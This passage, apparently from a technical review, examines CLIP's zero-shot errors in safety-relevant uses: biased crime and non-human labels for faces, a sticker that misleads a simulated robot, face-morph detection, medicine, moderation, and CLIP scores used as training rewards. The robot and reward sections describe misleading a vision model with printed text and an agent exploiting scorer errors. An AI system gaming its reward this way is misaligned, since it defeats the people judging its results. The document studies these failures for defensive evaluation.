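Another way to catch unknown classes is to add words that are far in meaning from the real class names, so that a photo of an unknown class, such as a giraffe, can match one of them instead. NegLabel, an earlier method in the same comparison, does this. With the B/16 model, it helped on ImageNet. It was worse than the top probability at spotting unknown classes that resemble the known ones in satellite images (65.9% against 71.9%) and textures (55.0% against 61.8%). This may be because a new kind of texture still fits the name of a known texture better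 than an unrelated word.

Choosing a good second classifier may take more than finding one whose errors overlap as little as possible with those of the first, which means a low κ. *LE-GDA* (Maniamfu, Kiketa and colleagues, October 2026) built classifiers from different layers of the same CLIP image encoder, using 16 labelled pictures per class, and combined them with the zero-shot classifier. Average accuracy over 11 datasets was 79.5%, compared with 78.0% using only the final embedding. Combining several variants of the final embedding did not typically improve accuracy, so the combined classifiers do have to draw on different information.

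The earlier layers corrected some of the final embedding's errors, but Maniamfu and colleagues leave open which property of those layers produces the gain. Low error overlap is therefore a reasonable first test for a second classifier, but labelled pictures are still needed to check whether the classifier helps. The gain also depended on labelled pictures. When the settings came from other datasets, it shrank to 0.6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.096).

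### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement can also give an early sign that a classifier is doing worse in a new place. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) estimates accuracy on new, unlabelled pictures from how often several classifiers agree. It builds on an observation about groups of models. Their accuracies on familiar and on new pictures often lie on a straight line, after a transformation with the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ:

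$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}})+b$$

When they do, the rates at which pairs of models agree tend to lie on a line with the same a and b. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on new pictures from its known accuracy on familiar ones. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a classifier that is right on 84% of familiar pictures should be right on about 69% of the new ones.

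The method needs at least three classifiers, and its estimates depend on what makes them differ. In the experiments with CLIP, the classifiers used the same OpenCLIP image encoder and differed only in their trained class vectors. Starting the training from different random vectors gave accuracy estimates that were off by an average of 14.6% of the true accuracy on distorted CIFAR-10 pictures. Changing the order of the training pictures instead gave an average error of 37.0%, because the classifiers then agreed too often on the distorted pictures. A zero-shot classifier's vectors come from the text encoder, so they have no random start to vary.

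In one test of medical images from different laboratories, accuracy on familiar images didn't predict accuracy on new ones. The agreement rates didn't form a line either, so a user could have seen without labels that the method wouldn't work there.

Such an estimate could show that errors are much more common in pictures from a camera in a new location, but it can't identify which pictures are misclassified. The estimate would also be too high if the objects had written notes on them and every classifier processed those notes through the same encoder.

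## What do these errors mean for safety-relevant uses?

Accuracy gives every error equal weight, but in use some errors matter far more than others. Labelling a stranger's photo "criminal" or missing a melanoma can do serious harm, while labelling a croissant "French loaf" hardly matters.

### Labels applied to people

A zero-shot classifier will sort photos of people by any words someone types in, including words that no photo could justify. OpenAI tested this when it introduced CLIP. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP L/14 classify 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. The labels CLIP could choose from were 14 names for combinations of race and gender, three crime-related names ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

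| FairFace group | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave photos of Black people a non-human label almost twice as often as photos of the next-highest group. The crime column is harder to interpret because the race names compete with the crime names. If "East Asian man" fits its photos very well, CLIP will rarely choose "thief", regardless of what it associates with East Asian faces. The groups could rank differently if the label list had no race names.

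Children aged three to nine fared worst, with 35.0% receiving one of the seven harmful labels. The original list had no suitable label for a child, which was the same problem as the missing croissant label. When the researchers added "child" to the list, the figure fell to 4.3%. For people in their thirties, who already had a suitable label, it only fell from 13.9% to 13.4%.

Removing the harmful class names would prevent all of these errors. Nothing in a portrait shows whether someone is a thief, so that label has no legitimate use here.

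A similar problem appears when a program returns every label above a minimum probability. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with photos of members of Congress and 300 occupations. With the minimum set at 4%, the most probable labels for both genders included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

Later audits show how much the list of labels affects the results. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, kept the seven harmful names but offered only one alternative, "human being". They tested 14 OpenCLIP models on portraits of 597 people, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. B/32 models trained on LAION-400M labelled 99.5% of the Black men "criminal", compared with 79.6% for those trained on the larger LAION-2B. For L/14 models, however, the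 figure was 65 percentage points higher with the larger dataset.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports that OpenAI's CLIP, given the same eight names, associated nearly 87% of the faces with the harmful ones. "Human being" is correct for every portrait, but few people would write it in a caption. OpenAI's own test included 14 descriptions that were more ordinary, and no racial group received crime labels more than 25% of the time. The two tests used different photos, so the choice of labels may not explain the whole difference. Adding "man" and "woman" to the eight names would be a simple way to check how much the labels matter.

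Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, measured how unequally a model gives out crime labels as well as how often. If the model gives such a label to a share $p_A$ of one group and a smaller share $p_B$ of another, the gap is

$$S=\frac{p_A-p_B}{p_B}$$

OpenAI's L/14 assigned crime labels to 13% of FairFace portraits, with a gap of 0.23 between men and women. An OpenCLIP L/14 trained on LAION-2B assigned them to 3%, with a gap of 2.65. If the portraits show equal numbers of men and women, OpenAI's model mislabels about 12% of one gender and 14% of the other, and the OpenCLIP model about 1% and 5%. The difference is around 3 percentage points for both models, but OpenAI's model mislabels about four times as many people despite its smaller gap.

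Reducing a CLIP model's gender gap can lead it to give more people crime labels. One correction removes the directions associated with gender and race from the text embeddings. It cut the gender gap of OpenAI's B/32 model from 1.19 to 0.11 but raised the share of people given a crime label from 8% to 28%.

Al Sahili and colleagues also conclude that training on LAION instead of OpenAI's data narrows the gender gap and widens the racial one. But in their results for crime labels, the gender gap grew in three of four comparisons and the racial gap shrank in three of four. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, a study of 131 CLIP models by Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, supports their broader claim that training data shapes these biases. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that nearly all crime words lean towards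 men in both the dataset's captions and a CLIP model. However, the size of the bias in the captions only weakly predicted its size in the model.

Some errors in classifying people come from a constant bias toward one label, and these are easier to reduce. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026), CLIP L/14 labelled pictures of only the eye region as male or female. It was right for 98.8% of the men and 54.9% of the women. Moving the threshold between the two labels changed these figures to 82.5% and 87.6% and raised overall accuracy from 75.6% to 85.3%, still well below the 95.5% for whole faces.

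Newer encoders can highlight the part of a picture that best fits a text. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) tested one with crime words and occupation words on pictures of several people. The model highlighted Black faces more often for crime words than for occupation words, by 4.7 percentage points on real faces and 9.2 on generated ones. "Criminal", "thief" and "terrorist" didn't occur in any of the 2.3 million phrases used to train the model to highlight parts of pictures, so it may have learned these associations in earlier training.

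### Robots

A household robot acts on its classifier's answers, so a misclassification can make it pick up the wrong object. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested this in a simulated home, where a robot had to find an object, pick it up and take it to another place. An object detector drew a box around each object in view. CLIP compared the contents of each box with the name of the requested object, and if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.28, the robot stored that location on its map as the target.

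The researchers placed a sticker with the name of the requested object closer to the robot's starting point than the object itself. They used the 59 of 1,199 tasks in which the robot, without a sticker, either succeeded or failed only when putting the object down. With the sticker, it picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 (67.8%). In 37 of those cases it took the sticker, and in the other three it took a knife standing in front of the sticker.

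The 67.8% figure comes from a robot the researchers had modified. The original used only the object detector, which doesn't respond to written words, and they added CLIP to represent other robots that rely on it. They also placed the stickers where the robot would easily see them. Repeating the test with blank stickers would show how much the words contributed. Still, this kind of error doesn't require an attacker, since many household boxes and jars have words on them.

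A stricter threshold wouldn't help. The right object scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25, so a threshold high enough to exclude the sticker would also exclude the right object.

Iranmanesh and Liu suggest three safeguards, which they did not test: confirming an object from several angles before storing it, treating anything with printed text on it as doubtful, and running the classifier again just before grasping. Repeating the classification from other angles or before grasping may achieve little if the robot uses the same CLIP model each time, because a sticker that is legible from several angles will mislead it repeatedly. In the experiment, the sticker was still in view when the robot reached for the object. Looking for printed text adds new information, as would checking whether the object is shaped like a cup.

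### Identity checks

A face morph blends photos of two people into one picture that can pass as either. Both people may be able to use an identity document that contains one. Caldeira, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *MADPromptS*, tested whether CLIP L/14 could detect morphs without training on them. ("MAD" here stands for morphing attack detection, not the competition between classifiers.) The two class texts were "face image morphing attack" and "bona-fide presentation", both terms from an international standard.

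The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of morphs the detector misses equals the share of genuine photos it wrongly flags. Adding a full stop to both texts lowered the average equal error rate from 15.79% to 14.33%. The table shows the rates for six ways of making morphs.

| Morphing method | Without full stop | With full stop |
|---|---|---|
| FaceMorpher | 17.70% | 18.10% |
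| MIPGAN I | 6.90% | 5.40% |
| MIPGAN II | 3.40% | 3.50% |
| OpenCV | 16.26% | 16.06% |
| WebMorph | 17.60% | 18.40% |
| MorDIFF | 32.90% | 24.50% |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from MorDIFF, and morphs from three other methods became slightly harder to detect. Caldeira and colleagues recommend the full stop because it matches CLIP's training, but that doesn't explain why it helped so much with MorDIFF.

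An identity check is unlikely to use the threshold behind these rates, because it would stop one genuine person in seven. If the detector may wrongly flag only 1% of genuine photos, the full stop raises the share of missed morphs from 49.98% to 56.40%. These figures are uncertain because there were only 204 genuine photos, so the 1% limit allows just two false flags.

Other choices mattered more. Scaling the colours as in CLIP's training had already lowered the average equal error rate from 29.93% to 15.79%. Averaging 40 variants of each text, such as "frontal face image morphing attack" and "smiling face image morphing attack", lowered it further, to 11.62%. The researchers chose this set of variants by comparing seven sets on the same pictures they used to report the result, so it may do worse on new pictures. Even with these texts, when the detector was allowed to flag 1% of genuine photos,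 it missed 48% of morphs, which is too many for it to be the only check.

### Medicine

A clinic might use the classifier to choose which skin photos a doctor sees first. The worst error is labelling a melanoma harmless, and overall accuracy can be high even when the classifier does this often. If 20 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, a classifier that labels everything harmless is 98% accurate.

Ordinary CLIP models aren't suited to classifying medical images. CLIP did much worse than BiomedCLIP on skin lesions, and even BiomedCLIP was wrong more than half the time. Models trained on medical images can also be misled by writing in the image, as the melanoma test with WhyLesionCLIP showed. Medical images often contain writing, such as the letter on an X-ray that marks the left or right side.

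Errors can also be more common in some groups of patients than in others. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu et al., 2025) compared CLIP-style models for chest X-rays with radiologists. The models missed disease more often in disadvantaged groups, especially in Black women. A high overall detection rate can hide such a difference, just as good average calibration can hide the errors on stone bridges.

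### Filtering pictures and training data

A moderation filter decides which pictures a website removes. Most pictures are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong removals than right ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million pictures break the rules, and the filter catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the others. It then removes 950 pictures correctly and 9,990 wrongly. If the errors are systematic, the filter will repeatedly remove the same kinds of harmless picture, such as medical photos or paintings of nudes. People also try to get prohibited pictures past filters, and accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor measure of how well a filter blocks these attempts.

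People also use CLIP to filter training data for other models. The makers of LAION's collections kept an image and its text only if CLIP gave them a cosine similarity above a threshold, which Birhane and colleagues give as 0.3 or 0.28. Such a filter removes correctly captioned images when CLIP scores the match too low. In the invented polar bear example, the photo on snow had a cosine of 0.30 with "polar bear" and the one on grass 0.27, so a threshold of 0.28 would keep the first and drop the second. The next model would then have even fewer polar bears on grass in its training data, and would probably associate the bear more strongly with snow.

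For the same reason, the filter probably discards many photos with rare names or captions in other languages, and keeps photos that contain their caption as text. Al Sahili and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which keeping only English data created cultural and socioeconomic blind spots.

The effect of filtering training data on fairness is hard to predict. *FairDeDup* (2024) reports that removing near-duplicates from LAION-400M strengthened some biases in the resulting models and weakened others. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) compared over 100 zero-shot CLIP models on photos of faces. Models trained on the web collection CommonPool tended to treat groups more equally than those trained on the more strictly filtered DataComp, but were less accurate. Their lower accuracy may partly explain this, since a model that guesses at random treats every group the same.

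### Rewards for training agents

CLIP can also score how well a picture fits a goal described in words, and a training program can use this score as a reward. In 2024, Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP this way to teach a simulated humanoid poses such as kneeling.

Write CLIP's score for a picture as

$$s=q+e$$

where q is how well the picture really fits the goal and e is CLIP's error. A photo that someone uploads to be classified wasn't chosen for its e. Training an agent favours whatever raises s, so it favours a large e as much as a large q.

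Suppose many pictures fit the goal equally well and the errors in CLIP's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best-scoring of 100 such pictures has an expected error of about 0.025, and the best of a million about 0.049. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.03 was enough to make "waffle iron" a near-certain answer. An agent may find even larger errors, because it moves towards higher scores instead of picking pictures at random.

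DiG-IN deliberately ran a search of this kind and found pictures of waffles without a waffle iron. An agent is more limited because it can only produce pictures that its body and surroundings allow. It can't adjust single pixels, so it can't create most adversarial perturbations. But if it can move the camera, it might find a viewpoint from which CLIP classifies an untidy room as tidy.

A rising reward can't reveal such an error, because the error is part of the reward. People or a differently trained model need to judge the agent's results. If the CLIP score keeps rising while their ratings fall, the agent has probably started to exploit CLIP's errors.

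### OpenAI's position on deployed use

OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP L/14 lists "any deployed use case of the model" as out of scope, whether commercial or not. OpenAI also advises against uses such as image search in a restricted setting, unless someone has tested the model thoroughly on that task with a fixed list of classes. One reason it gives is that CLIP's performance varies with the class list. Surveillance and facial recognition are out of scope however well the model performs, and OpenAI says the model should be used only in English.

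CLIP can partly do facial recognition, which is a banned use. Agarwal and colleagues found that L/14, without training for this task, identified 59.2% of celebrity photos when choosing from 100 names and 43.3% when choosing from 1,000.

Hugging Face, which hosts the card, counted 6.4 million downloads of the model in the preceding month. Many of these may be automatic or for research, so the number doesn't show how widely people disregard the card. The card doesn't apply to other developers' models, but some of those developers give similar warnings. *DataComp* (2023) doesn't condone using models trained on CommonPool for any decisions involving people.

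### Checking a hard-hat camera

Suppose a camera at the gate of a building site should alert a guard when someone enters without a hard hat. OpenAI's model card rules out its own CLIP models for this because it is a deployed use and close to surveillance, so the example assumes another developer's CLIP model whose terms allow it. Missing a bare-headed person is the more serious error, since a false alert only makes the guard glance at the screen.

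The developer should first choose labels that describe what is visible, because CLIP handles negation poorly. These could include "a bare-headed person", "a person wearing a baseball cap", "a person wearing a turban", "a person wearing a hard hat" and "an empty gateway". Any answer except the last two triggers an alert. The developer should compare wordings on one set of labelled photos and test the chosen wording on another. These tests won't reveal problems with headgear that nobody thought of, such as a bicycle helmet, which may match "hard hat" best.

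The next step is to run the classifier and a supervised hard-hat detector on perhaps 100,000 unlabelled pictures from the gate. People then label the 300 on which the two models disagree most, as in the MAD competition. This can reveal unexpected kinds of error, but it can't show how common they are, and it misses errors that both models make.

Estimating how often the classifier misses a bare head takes a random sample. If it misses none of n randomly chosen bare-headed people, the highest miss rate p still compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves

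$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Testing 300 bare-headed people without a miss rules out miss rates above about 1%, while testing 30 rules out only those above about 10%. Bare-headed people may be rare at the gate, so finding enough of them can take a long time.

Many building sites have a sign that reads "hard hat area", which could cause a typographic error without anyone intending it. To test for this, the developer can photograph the same bare-headed volunteers with the sign covered and uncovered. Other pairs of photos can each vary one other thing, such as the lettering on a jacket, the light, or the vehicle in the background. If the sign suppresses alerts, cropping the pictures to people's heads may help. These tests cover only the words and backgrounds the developer thought to try, and volunteers posing for a photo are probably easier to classify than people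 hurrying through the rain.

The developer should also measure misses and false alerts separately by gender, skin tone, hairstyle and head covering, and for combinations of these. Each group needs its own sample, so ruling out miss rates above 1% in seven groups takes at least 2,100 photos of bare-headed people. A difference between groups doesn't show what caused it. In *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) varied one attribute of a face at a time and found that age, gender and race all changed CLIP's judgments. They warn that studies that don't control for other visible attributes may reach wrong conclusions about bias. At the gate, one group might have a higher miss rate because its members mostly work at night, in poor light. They would be less safe whatever the cause, but in this case adding a lamp might solve the problem.

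The last step is a rule for deciding which pictures the guard checks. The guard could check every picture where CLIP gives "hard hat" a probability below some threshold or where the second model disagrees with CLIP. The site should set the threshold using labelled photos and the number of misses it is willing to accept. If 2,000 people enter each day and the rule selects 5% of the pictures, the guard has 100 to check.

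Errors that both models make with high confidence will still get through. To look for them, the guard can also check 20 random pictures a day from those that passed without an alert, or 600 over 30 days. Even if none shows a bare head, the true share could be as high as 0.5%, or nine or ten people a day. These figures also assume that the guard examines each picture carefully, which becomes less likely after hundreds of false alerts. A new camera, another model or a reworded label requires new tests. Given the face-morph study's results, even an added full stop should count as rewording.
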